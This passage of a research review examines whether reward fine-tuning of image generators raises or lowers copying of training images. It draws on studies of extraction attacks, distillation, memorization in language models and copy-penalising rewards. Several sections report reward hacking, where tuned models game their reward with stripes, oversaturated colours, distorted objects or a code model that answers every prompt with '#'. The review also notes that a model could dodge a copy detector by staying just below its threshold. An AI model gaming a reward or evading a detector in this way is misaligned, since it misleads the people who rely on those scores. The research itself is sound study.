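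A copy can survive when most other images disappear, particularly if it has a high reward, so losing most images does not necessarily mean losing most copies. Recall also falls when a model's images change without becoming less varied. With CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced slightly more varied images than usual, but its recall was only 0.66.

### Do collapsed images look more like photographs?

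The loss of variety sometimes means more copying, but tuning can also make images less natural, and which of these happens seems to depend on the reward and how long training lasts. No measurement from these experiments settles the question. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO both report FID, but they compare the tuned images with the reference model's images instead of real ones. Their scores therefore measure how far the tuned images have moved from the reference model's output, but not whether they have moved towards photographs or away from them.

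#### Signs of reward hacking

Much of the evidence for unnatural images comes from reward hacking, in which tuning raises the score without making the images look better to people. McAllister and colleagues saw two forms of it after long training. Flow-GRPO produced grid-like patterns that came and went. At one point, strong horizontal stripes appeared in images for almost all prompts, but they were gone five epochs later. Their own method made colours increasingly saturated.

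The wording of a reward can also change how realistic the images look. McAllister and colleagues describe images trained with PickScore alone as having a recognisable AI-generated look. When they rewarded images that a vision-language model judged to be photorealistic and to match the caption, most had realistic lighting.

Rewards for following instructions can also distort images. In Flow-GRPO, tuning for correct object counts and positions without a penalty lowered a score for freedom from visual distortion from 4.07 to 2.77. With a penalty, the score was 4.01 and the model followed the instructions just as accurately.

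Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the damage from several rewards. They used Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. Tuning on HPS, a human-preference reward, made colours too bright, while a reward based on detecting the requested objects made scenes simpler. Every reward they tried also led to distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

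These defects can survive tuning because the rewards often fail to penalize them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of the pairs and an aesthetic reward in 42%, so neither did much better than guessing. A reward they designed to detect defects was correct about 80% of the time.

However, average realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.36 before tuning to between 0.41 and 0.49 with the existing rewards. Tuning can therefore make images more realistic on average while producing obvious errors. The result may not apply to diffusion models.

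#### What this means for detecting copies

Distorted or unnatural images are less likely to be faithful copies of photographs. But a test based only on pixel distance could also show a fall in copying when tuning had merely changed the colours. If tuning made every pixel value in a perfect copy 0.15 higher, on the scale from 0 to 1, the distance from the original would be 0.15, which is the cut-off in the main attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. People would still recognise the picture.

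Simpler scenes could cause the opposite error. SSCD sometimes gives false matches between images with simple textures, so a reward that favours plain backgrounds might raise the measured copying rate without producing more copies. Researchers would need to inspect a sample of the matches by eye before and after tuning.

### How does collapse cause false alarms?

The main attack for extracting training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 first selected captions for which at least ten of 500 generated images were nearly identical. If a model has lost variety, many ordinary prompts could pass this filter.

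Even a small loss of variety could make the search return many more false positives than copies. The attack used 350,000 captions and found about 100 copies. If tuning made only 1% of those captions produce repeated images, the filter would flag 3,500 captions, most of which might have nothing to do with memorization.

Webster's less compute-intensive tests could have the same problem. A model that always generates the same portrait, even one that isn't in its training images, would produce matching edges from different starting noise and might also produce a recognisable picture after a single denoising step.

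Comparing the flagged images with the training set removes most of these false alarms, because a repeated new image has no close match there. Outsiders can't run that check on models such as Midjourney, whose training data is secret. They can show that such a model repeats an image, but they need to find the original picture elsewhere to show that the model copied it.

Running the same prompts on the reference model only partly helps distinguish collapse from copying. If repetition appears only after tuning, collapse is a likely explanation, but the repeated image could still be a copy of a training image. The reference model might have produced it once in 200 attempts, too rarely for the filter to detect, and tuning might have made it the usual result.

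## What happened to copying when models were trained further?

Further training increased copying in some experiments and reduced it in others. No one seems to have published a count of an image generator's copies before and after reward fine-tuning. The closest evidence is a 2023 count for two models that other developers made by training Stable Diffusion 1 further. One made about as many exact copies as Stable Diffusion 1 and the other made about a quarter more, but both made fewer template copies.

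The other two image experiments are less relevant because they did not use a reward. In one, researchers trained a generator on its own pictures of a celebrity and could then recover training photographs that they could not recover before. In the other, distillation, which trains a faster version of a generator, removed most of the copying in small models. In language models, memorization fell after reinforcement learning in one study and rose in another.

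### Two further-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1

OpenJourney and Realistic Vision both started from Stable Diffusion 1. OpenJourney's developers trained it on images and prompts from Midjourney, which made it better at fantasy and surreal pictures. Realistic Vision is designed to produce photorealistic images. After his attack on Stable Diffusion, Webster tested both models with the prompts he had found.

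| Model | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of another caption's image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 | 153 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 | 116 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 32 | 15 | 137 |

Webster tried only prompts that had already produced copies from Stable Diffusion 1, so some decline was likely whatever the extra training did. The lower totals therefore don't show that further training reduced copying. The rise in exact copies from Realistic Vision is more informative, because this choice of prompts made a rise less likely.

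Even so, the 19 extra copies could have several causes. Webster counted an exact copy if at least one attempt came within a pixel distance of 0.12 of the caption's training image. A model that produces sharper photographs could bring a loose copy under that limit without memorizing anything new. The two models may also have started from a different release of Stable Diffusion 1 than the one he attacked, and the releases differ in how long they were trained.

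The count also includes each image only once, however often it appears, so the total would not rise if a prompt went from producing a copy 10% of the time to 90%.

Neither model isolates the effect of a reward. OpenJourney was trained by supervised fine-tuning on images from Midjourney. If most of those were images that Midjourney users had liked, the set would resemble the preferred images in a preference dataset, but without rejected images for comparison. Realistic Vision's emphasis on photographs is relevant because tuning to preference rewards can also make images more photorealistic. Realistic Vision still copies enough that *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) used it to test a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that reduces copying during sampling.

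### A generator trained on its own pictures

Policy-gradient tuning trains a generator on images it has just made. In *Shake to Leak*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) did something similar without a reward and found that it exposed original training photographs.

In one study, researchers chose 40 celebrities and had Stable Diffusion 1.1 make pictures of each from prompts such as "The face of" plus the name. They fine-tuned the model on those generated pictures for 100 epochs, generated 5,000 new images of the same person and looked for close matches to training photographs. They counted a match only if the training set contained at most ten near-identical images, which excluded the heavily duplicated pictures that earlier attacks mostly recovered.

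Researchers recovered fewer than 0.5 photographs per celebrity on average before fine-tuning, and up to 15.8 afterwards. The most effective method combined DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a particular subject, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The team then kept this method but changed the fine-tuning images. The membership score in the table measures how well a test distinguishes training photographs from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

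| Images used for fine-tuning | Membership score | Photographs recovered per celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.712 | 0 |
| Unrelated images | 0.698 | 0 |
| Photographs from the same domain that were not in the training set | 0.705 | 12.1 |
| The model's own images of the person | 0.766 | 15.8 |
| Training photographs of the person | 0.783 | 20.6 |

Fine-tuning a model on its own generated images increased leakage almost as much as fine-tuning it on the real training photographs. Fine-tuning on unrelated images slightly reduced leakage. Randomly changing the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 also lowered the membership score, so disturbing the model was not enough to expose the photographs.

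Copying also depended on which weights were fine-tuned. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned every part of the system on the model's own images, they recovered no photographs. They attribute this to the encoder and decoder, which convert between pixels and the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion removes noise. Fine-tuning only those parts reduced leakage.

Textual Inversion, a method that changes only the numbers representing the words of the prompt, recovered an average of 14.2 photographs per celebrity. It leaves the image network unchanged, so that network must already have been able to produce the photographs. Fine-tuning made them easier to produce, which means the copying rate can rise sharply without any new memorization.

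These results are weaker evidence about exact copying than they first appear. The paper gives the pixel-distance limit as 0.1 in its method and 0.15 beside its results. Two different portraits with similar framing and plain backgrounds can also be close in pixel distance. Recovering so many rarely duplicated photographs is surprising too, since most of the copied images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had at least 100 near-duplicates.

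Reward fine-tuning also differs from this attack in ways that probably make leakage less likely. It usually covers many subjects, whereas Li and colleagues trained on one person at a time. It also generates new images as the model changes and favours the ones that score well. The risk seems greatest when somebody tunes a model on a narrow set of prompts, for example to make better portraits of one public figure.

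### Distillation reduced copying

Developers often distil a trained diffusion model by training a "student" to produce in a few steps what the original "teacher" produces in many. Jiang and Zou (2026) measured copying before and after one such method, consistency distillation, in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*. This method trains the student to predict the same finished image from two neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to image.

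The teacher models were first made to memorize training images, mainly by training them on small datasets. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an output counted as a copy if its SSCD score with a training image was above 0.6.

| Dataset | Training images | Copies from the teacher | Copies from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 21.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 17.4% | 2.7% |
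| ImageNet | 10,000 | 18.6% | 1.7% |

Jiang and Zou found that students copied less than teachers of similar image quality, as measured by FID, so worse images alone do not explain the difference. They also trained models on data in which only some image classes contained repeats. The teachers copied mainly from those classes, and distillation reduced that copying with little effect on the other classes.

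Distillation reduced copying much less in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To make it memorize, this teacher was fine-tuned on 200 captioned images, each repeated ten times, mixed with 600 to 1,000 other images. With the smallest mixture, distillation lowered the average SSCD score only from 0.36 to 0.34, and the 95th percentile from 0.55 to 0.51. Images also matched their prompts slightly less well after distillation in every Stable Diffusion test, which could account for some of the drop in SSCD scores.

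Jiang and Zou explain the effect by analysing a simplified network mathematically. In that network, distillation mostly updates patterns shared by many images and barely changes the ones tied to individual images. The students' copying tended to rise slowly as distillation went on, but it stayed well below the teacher's level for all 500,000 steps.

The distillation loss has no term that favours images people like, so the result can't be applied directly to reward fine-tuning. But it shows that a second stage of training can remove copies while image quality stays about the same. It also complicates comparisons between released models, because a developer may tune a generator to a reward and then distil it. If the distilled model copies less than the original, the distillation could be responsible.

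Other kinds of distillation may preserve more copies. In *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, Li, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains the student to match the teacher's overall distribution of images. The student can produce those images from different starting noise than the teacher, but on handwritten digits, the same noise usually gave nearly the same picture in both models. They call this "copying", though it is unrelated to copying training images, and their teachers showed no sign of memorization. A student that follows its teacher this closely might also reproduce any training images the teacher copies.

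### Fine-tuning on small sets of new images

Many studies of fine-tuning count copies of the images used for fine-tuning rather than copies of the original training set. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on between 400 and 2,000 pictures of ten kinds of object. When captions named the kind of object, 46.9% of outputs were copies after training on 400 pictures, compared with 0.2% after training on 2,000. When every picture had the same plain caption, the figures were 22% and 0.06%. LoRA led to less copying than training all the weights.

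A model can still copy images from a large training set if it is trained for long enough. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) induced memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training it on 2,500 captioned photographs for 500 epochs.

Fine-tuning repeatedly on a small selection of high-scoring images, such as the 400 best, could produce a model that copies those images. The reward would be only an indirect cause. Methods that keep generating new images avoid most of this repetition.

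### Film frames from Midjourney v6

In a January 2024 *IEEE Spectrum* article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published images from Midjourney v6, a commercial image generator, that closely matched frames from well-known films. Nobody outside the company can test whether preference tuning contributed to this copying, because Midjourney has not released a version of v6 from before any such tuning.

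Midjourney v4 had already produced copies in Webster's tests. Between v4 and v6, the company could have changed the training data, the network, the captions and the sampler, any of which can affect copying.

Duplication is a simpler explanation for the film frames. Diffusion models tend to copy images that recur with similar captions, and publicity stills and trailer frames appear on many websites, often beside the film's title. A user who names a film in the prompt is also asking for something close to an existing picture. Preference tuning could have made the copies more frequent or sharper, but the images alone don't show whether it did.

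*GenAI Confessions* (2025) provides more systematic evidence that Midjourney v6 retains traces of its training data. The researchers gave it existing pictures as starting points, and its outputs stayed closer to the originals when these were classed as training images than when they were similar pictures from outside the training set. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed the same pattern, and it came out before the main reward fine-tuning methods.

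### What reinforcement learning changes in an image generator

Two studies from November 2026 examined how reward fine-tuning changes image generators. Neither measured how often the models copied training images, but both suggest that tuning mostly makes a model better at using what it has already learned.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compared a generator before and after Flow-GRPO. On four skills, including counting and colours, a single image from the tuned model met the request about as often as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. For counting, the success rate on new prompts rose from 55% to 94%.

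We can estimate how much reward fine-tuning might change the copying rate. Suppose a prompt produces a copy 5% of the time, and tuning has the same effect as generating eight images and keeping the one with the highest reward. If a copy always scores higher than a new image, the copying rate rises to 34%, the chance that at least one of the eight is a copy. If a copy always scores lower, the rate falls almost to zero. If copies score no differently from new images, the rate stays at 5%.

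Tuning had a larger effect on prompts that asked for two objects in a particular arrangement. The original model succeeded on 16% of its images, and with 32 attempts it solved 69% of the prompts. After tuning, it succeeded on 94% and solved every prompt. So reward fine-tuning can make a very rare kind of image common, but here the reward checked for exactly that arrangement, whereas an ordinary reward does not check whether an image matches a training photograph.

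*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested how much of the improvement from reward fine-tuning requires new weights. The researchers left the original generator unchanged and added a small set of fixed vectors, the same for every prompt, to its internal activations. This recovered most of the reward gained by six image models and two video models that others had tuned with policy gradients. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gain came mainly from the early denoising steps and from the prediction that uses the prompt.

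If tuning mostly steers a generator in this way, memorized images probably remain in its weights and tuning only changes how often they appear. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the early steps are also when guidance determines whether the output is a copy or a new image, so steering there could plausibly change the copying rate in either direction. The study did not cover direct preference methods or reward backpropagation, which might change the network more deeply.

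### Reinforcement learning and memorized text

The most direct measurements of memorization before and after reinforcement learning come from language models, but there are few of them. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes research on this stage of training as limited.

#### Code completion

In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tracked memorized text through each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language-model counterpart of reward fine-tuning. They mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, and 6,554 Python programs written by a larger model. In 1,489 of the programs, they replaced a file's location with an invented one that looked personal, such as a folder under someone's full name.

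To test for memorization, the researchers gave the model the start of a program and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a program as memorized if at most about 10% of the text differed and a control model that had never seen the program did not produce a close match. The control matters because code is often predictable, so any competent model can get parts of it right, such as a closing bracket, without having memorized them.

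The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the programs, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on them. Of 319 ordinary programs that the model had memorized, 43% to 47% stayed memorized, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. This is slightly under half, although the paper's abstract calls it a majority.

How often the model reproduced the personal-looking file locations depended heavily on the penalty. The rate was 54.8% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was still 54.8% with a penalty strength of 0.5, but 46.8% with 0.1 and 12.6% with 0.005. The reward did not particularly favor keeping the old text, so the model reproduced it less often when the penalty was weaker.

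In a second set of tests, Pappu and colleagues checked whether a model can pick up text from the reward model's training data. They put the programs into that data and used only their openings as prompts for reinforcement learning. They also tried IPO, a direct preference method that is related to DPO and trains on the stored examples themselves.

| Text the model might repeat | After supervised fine-tuning on it | After RLHF with it in the reward model's data | After IPO on it |
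|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 17.6% | 0.9% | 18.2% to 19.5% |
| Personal-looking file locations | 50% | 0% | 0.6% |

A reward model provides only a score, which contains little information about any single example. IPO trains the model directly on the text, and for ordinary programs it led to about as much memorization as supervised fine-tuning. But it hardly changed memorization of the file locations, so direct preference training does not always cause a model to memorize its training data. The comparison is imperfect because the IPO tests used different models, Gemma 2B and 7B.

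A model can lose variety without memorizing anything. In one run with a very weak penalty and a reward model trained on these programs, the model ended up answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the examples rated as good, so the reward model had probably learned to give them high scores. A similar failure occurs when a reward-tuned image generator draws the same new picture every time.

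#### A reward that favours recall

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) got the opposite result in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They trained three language models on 1,052 short factual questions, none involving email addresses, and rewarded correct answers. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed.

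DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, recalled 15.5% of the addresses before this training and 37% afterwards. Qwen3.5-397B went from 5% to 13.5%, and Qwen3-8B from 0.5% to 5%. The team left out addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. They also asked for 100 invented addresses as a control, and the models recalled none of these before or after the training. The models had therefore become better at retrieving real addresses, not just more willing to guess.

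The increase may be somewhat overstated because the results come from each model's best checkpoint during training, but it is large and appears in all three models. It also isn't explained by models refusing less, since DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate was exactly the same before and after training.

The training used GRPO, the method that Flow-GRPO adapts for images, without a KL penalty. This let the model move towards memorized material, whereas the weak penalty in the code experiment let the model move away from it. The reward most likely explains the difference. Answering questions about obscure people and places requires recalling details from the original training data, and getting better at this seems to have improved the model's recall of email addresses too.

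#### Memorized text that alignment had hidden

A model that rarely copies its training data after tuning can still have that data memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared the developer's versions of the language model Llama 3.1 405B from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version readily reproduced passages from copyrighted books, while the later one almost never did. Supervised fine-tuning on one novelist's books then brought back most of the memorized text, including passages by other authors.

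Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect. Synthetic images did expose real photographs in *Shake to Leak*, but those images came from the same generator and showed the people whose photographs the researchers were looking for, whereas the stories had little connection with the books.

#### Text from the reinforcement learning itself

Models can also memorize what they see during reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question. Among 100,000 outputs, they found several questions copied word for word from its reinforcement learning data. Many of these questions were also more probable than under the original model, in some cases rising from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

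In the code experiment, the model completed fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts from memory, even after 70 epochs. The two results are compatible because Barbero and colleagues searched for any match in a large sample, while Pappu and colleagues tested whether the model could complete each prompt from its first part. In a separate test on supervised data, Barbero and colleagues found at least ten times as much memorization when they compared texts by meaning as when they compared them character by character. Strict pixel comparisons can similarly miss template copies.

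#### Less forgetting

Training a model on its own outputs also tends to preserve what it learned earlier. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how much worse they became at others. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and improved performance on the target task by a similar amount or more.

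Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting mainly because the model kept learning from fresh samples of its own. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting when it used correct answers that the original model had generated once, before training. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed much of the difference. The KL penalty was not the main reason, since removing it usually had little effect.

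Chen and colleagues explain this with a model that has one group of outputs for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old group to cover the new answers. Reinforcement learning can shift the new-task group towards those answers and leave the old group almost unchanged.

They measured accuracy on tasks, not the ability to repeat training text. A model could keep its general knowledge of a subject but lose the ability to repeat a page about it word for word.

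### What carries over to images

**The model may keep copying on unrelated prompts.** Policy-gradient tuning of an image generator also uses fresh samples, so it may leave much of the original model's behaviour intact. Most memorized captions never appear among the tuning prompts, so the simplest expectation is that the model's response to them changes little. But the evidence is indirect, and the experiment with email addresses shows that tuning on one subject can affect recall of another.

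A generator tuned to HPSv3 with policy gradients is unlikely to learn to copy the roughly 58,000 real photographs HPSv3 was trained on, because it receives only scores. The code model likewise did not learn the programs in its reward model's data. This is less certain for reward backpropagation, which passes back much more information than a score, and the language experiments included nothing similar.

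Direct preference methods are more likely to make a model copy the images they train on. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on each preferred image, much as IPO trained the language model on each preferred program. But Pick-a-Pic has about 900,000 pairs, while the code experiment used a few thousand examples. Copying in fine-tuned image models falls quickly as the dataset grows, so it is a greater concern for a company that tunes on a few hundred pairs from its own customers than for one that makes a single pass through Pick-a-Pic.

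Other findings from language models transfer less well. An image generator takes a prompt as input and doesn't normally produce one, so it can't output its tuning prompts as Open-Reasoner-Zero did. The code experiment measured only the model's most probable continuation, so a small change in probabilities could make a memorized program disappear from the results. An image generator starts from random noise, so the same change might only make a copy somewhat rarer. The code model had also memorized its programs during a recent round of fine-tuning, and images that appeared hundreds of times in a generator's original training may be harder to erase.

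The contrast between the code and email experiments is probably the most useful part of this evidence. Memorized text became rarer when the reward was unrelated to it and more common when the reward favoured accurate recall. Most image rewards favour attractive pictures that fit the prompt, and many new pictures can meet that standard. Recall matters more when a prompt names a particular painting, film or person, so if reward fine-tuning does increase copying, such prompts are a likely place to find it.

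## How can rewards be designed, and tuned models tested, to keep copying down?

The most direct way to discourage copying is to lower an image's reward when it closely matches a training picture. The best-known attempt has large reported improvements, but its published formulas leave doubt about what was measured. Another method reduces copying by adjusting the prompt while the image forms, without changing the generator. Developers introduced most other safeguards in reward fine-tuning for different reasons, and some could preserve copies or add new ones.

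Whatever the reward design, a model that produces few copies on well-known prompts may still have memorized some of its training images. A convincing test would generate hundreds of thousands of images from several versions of one model, match them to the training data and compare how often each version copies.

### Putting a penalty for copying into the reward

In *RLCP*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024) used DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion to make images less like protected pictures. They collected more than 1,000 Van Gogh paintings, about 1,000 pictures of cartoon characters and more than 500 portraits. They captioned each picture with software and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion as prompts.

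The reward compares each output with the picture behind its prompt. One part is the distance between the two images' CLIP lists. The other uses LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look to people. If d is the LPIPS distance, the perceptual similarity is

(1 − d) / (1 + d),

which is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge. The training also includes a KL penalty.

The combined copyright score fell from 55 to 28 for paintings, from 70 to 21 for cartoon characters and from 53 to 26 for portraits. Three methods for removing concepts from a model all lowered the score less. Image quality worsened, with FID (lower is better) rising by about five points in each case. Shi and colleagues attribute this rise to the model avoiding the protected pictures, which changes the overall mix of images.

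These results are hard to interpret. The score adds a CLIP distance, which is low for similar images, to a perceptual similarity, which is high for them, so a lower score could mean the images are either more or less similar. The printed reward formula also adds the perceptual similarity, although the text says that less similar images earn a higher reward. The pixel distance between generated and training images fell too, from 0.62 to 0.40 for paintings, and a smaller distance normally means a closer match. The team's code may use different signs from the paper, but the published numbers don't count copies and can't by themselves confirm that copying fell.

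#### How large would the penalty have to be?

The formula for the ideal tuned model gives a rough estimate of how large a penalty is needed. Suppose a detector subtracts a penalty P from the reward of every copy. If a copy would otherwise score Δ more than a new image, tuning multiplies the odds of a copy by exp((Δ − P)/β). A penalty equal to Δ only cancels the copy's advantage, so a prompt that produced copies 5% of the time before tuning would still do so afterward. If Δ/β = 2, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.1% requires a penalty of about 6β.

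A policy-gradient method can penalize only the copies that a model generates during training. Machine-written descriptions like those in the *RLCP* experiment may rarely produce copies, because models often reproduce a memorized image only when given particular captions. The tuning prompts would need to include some known to produce copies, especially those that do so only part of the time. Prompts that always produce copies would not help, since every sample would get the same penalty.

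A penalty for resembling training images could increase with similarity or apply only above a threshold. A graded penalty also discourages images that merely share a subject or style with a training picture. A threshold avoids penalising those images, but the model could learn to keep its copies just below the threshold by shifting the colours or changing a small region. Developers should therefore test the tuned model with a different similarity measure from the one in the reward.

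*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the similarity formula with a panel of three vision-language models. Each model scores how much protected content two images share, then receives the others' reasons and revises its score, for up to five rounds. Another model then gives a final score s. *CopyJudge* uses −log(s) as the reward for an agent that searches for starting noise that leads to less similar images. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but the same reward could in principle be used to tune them. Running a panel on every training sample would take far more compute than calculating an SSCD score.

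#### Teaching by comparison

Another option is a direct preference method, which *ParaPO* (2025) applies to language models. It finds passages that a model can continue almost word for word, has each one paraphrased, and trains the model with DPO to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

An image version would pair a copy of a training image with a new image for the same prompt and always mark the new one as preferred. This would also work for prompts that almost always produce copies, since the new image could come from another model or a changed prompt. The preferred images would need to vary, or the model might memorize those instead.

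### Steering the prompt away from a copy

RADS, the controller from *Steering Away from Memorization*, adjusts the encoded prompt at each of 50 denoising steps without changing the generator's weights. An encoded prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 77 × 768 numbers, too many to search efficiently, so a separate network compresses it to 64 numbers, which the controller adjusts.

The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, using the CLIP score between the finished image and the original prompt as the reward. They also limited the gap between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt, which is a warning sign of memorization. They set the limit at 9, which separated memorized examples from others with about 90% accuracy.

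Another network estimates the worst value the signal will reach later, so the controller can act before the copy forms. The controller has little time, since in one example applying guidance for only the first two steps was enough to reproduce the memorized picture.

| Generator and prompts | SSCD score before | SSCD score with RADS | CLIP score before | CLIP score with RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
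| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Webster's prompts | 0.636 | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, MemBench prompts | 0.503 | 0.145 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Realistic Vision, Webster's prompts | 0.584 | 0.199 | 0.318 | 0.284 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, Webster's prompts | 0.358 | 0.205 | 0.313 | 0.271 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 51 images it was made to memorize | 0.488 | 0.356 | 0.307 | 0.294 |

The controller trained on most of Webster's prompts but none from MemBench, so the second row is a better test of how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Similarity fell sharply there, but so did the match to the prompt. On 1,000 ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 0.312 to 0.308.

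When the researchers removed the constraint and trained the controller only to raise the CLIP score, the average SSCD similarity was 0.500, compared with 0.572 when the prompt was compressed and restored without steering. Rewarding prompt match on memorized prompts therefore did not increase copying here. However, the CLIP score was slightly lower with this controller (0.300) than with compression alone (0.305), so training may not have raised the reward at all. Random changes to the prompt could explain the lower similarity.

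Using RADS with a reward-tuned generator would probably mean training a new controller, which took about 15 hours on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and choosing a new limit for the warning signal. RADS might not work on a model that has absorbed guidance into its weights, and the researchers say they have not shown that it works without explicit guidance. Both RADS and the method from Joo and colleagues leave the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the generator can run it without either safeguard.

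### Safeguards that could preserve copies or add new ones

A strong KL penalty can preserve the reference model's copying, as it did in the code-completion experiment. This helps if the reward favours copies but hurts if the reward would have made them rarer. Variety bonuses like those in DRIFT and DiverseGRPO can reduce copying when copies dominate a prompt's samples, but can increase it when new images dominate.

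#### Adding stored images to the loss

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the usual KL penalty fails because it relies on the tuned model's own samples. As tuning proceeds, the model generates noisy intermediate images unlike any in the reference model's training. The reference model's predictions are unreliable for such images, so staying close to those predictions gives little protection. When the team tuned a video generator with a strong penalty, the measured KL stayed stable but noise patterns still appeared in the videos.

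Their method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with the ordinary denoising loss on a stored set of images or videos. It raises the reward on new samples while continuing to train on the stored ones. The ideal result is

p_tuned(x|c) ∝ p_data(x|c) × exp(r(x,c)/β),

where p_data is the distribution of the stored images.

This changes what the model could copy. If the stored set is a finite collection of photographs, p_data is zero for every other image, so the ideal model would produce only those photographs, and high-scoring ones most often. Real networks stop well short of this, as they do in ordinary training. But each time a stored example comes up, the basic version of DDRL uses it once for every combination of sample and denoising step, which is 80 times with the video settings of 8 samples and 10 steps. A small stored set could therefore make copying much more likely, especially in a long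 run.

DDRL also works with images generated by the reference model. Ye and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a reward for rendering text correctly. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82, close to Flow-GRPO's 0.85, and people preferred the DDRL images by 22 percentage points. With generated images, however, the formula reduces to the usual one, and the model would train again on any copies among the stored images.

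A developer could remove those copies before tuning. In the ideal case, the tuned model would then never produce them, because p_data would be zero for each one. In practice, they might fade slowly, because the network starts with them in its weights and may not sample them often enough to unlearn them. Ye and colleagues did not measure copying, so nobody has tested whether filtering helps.

#### Rewarding similarity to reference images

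Some newer rewards compare outputs with example pictures, which makes copying a greater risk than with a fixed preference score. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model alongside the generator. The reward model learns to tell high-quality reference images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make images that the reward model classifies as references. This makes reward hacking harder, because the reward model keeps learning to detect new ways the generator exploits it.

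In one version, the reward model adds a small classifier to DINO, an image-recognition network. When comparing aesthetic quality, people preferred the tuned images to those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 72% of the time. As few as 200 reference images were enough.

With so few references, the classifier could learn to recognise those particular images instead of good images in general. It would then give the highest rewards to copies of those pictures. Updating the classifier ten times for each generator update makes this more likely. GANs, which similarly train a generator against a classifier, also copy some of their training images.

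Mao and colleagues' similarity figures do not suggest widespread copying. The average DINO similarity between outputs and references rose only from 0.59 to about 0.62, whether the team used 200, 500 or 1,000 references. A few outputs could still be close copies without changing the average much, and the team did not look for them.

The reward for text rendering was more direct. It combined text accuracy with the CLIP similarity between the output and a reference image for the same prompt, so an exact copy of the reference would get the highest possible similarity. Many new images would also score well, because CLIP compares content more than fine detail. A reward based on SSCD or pixel distance, however, would almost by definition train the model to copy.

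Another generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference images for these experiments, so a model that copied them would not necessarily be copying anyone's photograph. The risk is greater when a developer uses real work as references. Mao and colleagues also used their method to teach a generator anime and science-fiction styles, and somebody could use it to teach a generator one artist's style from a few hundred pictures.

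### Why fewer copies do not prove removal

A model can stop copying an image when given its caption but still contain the image. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods that delete the weights apparently responsible for copying. With the original captions, these methods stopped most or all exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers could still retrieve nearly all of the images after one method and about seven in ten after the other. Their procedure almost never reproduced images the model had not memorized, so it was recovering stored images rather than creating them.

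They also found that different inputs could lead to the same memorized picture through different patterns of activity in the network, so deleting a few weights stops some inputs from producing the picture but not others. Retraining all the weights towards substitute pictures with similar content worked much better. Only 2% of the images remained retrievable, and FID improved slightly. Retraining with LoRA did not work.

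That failure matters because reward fine-tuning often uses LoRA to save memory. Mao and colleagues, for example, used it for Stable Diffusion 3. If LoRA could not remove memorized images when removal was the goal, it seems unlikely to remove them as a side effect of raising a reward. If copying fell after such a run, it would more likely be because the model still stored the images but had become harder to prompt into producing them.

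#### Removing a concept is a different task

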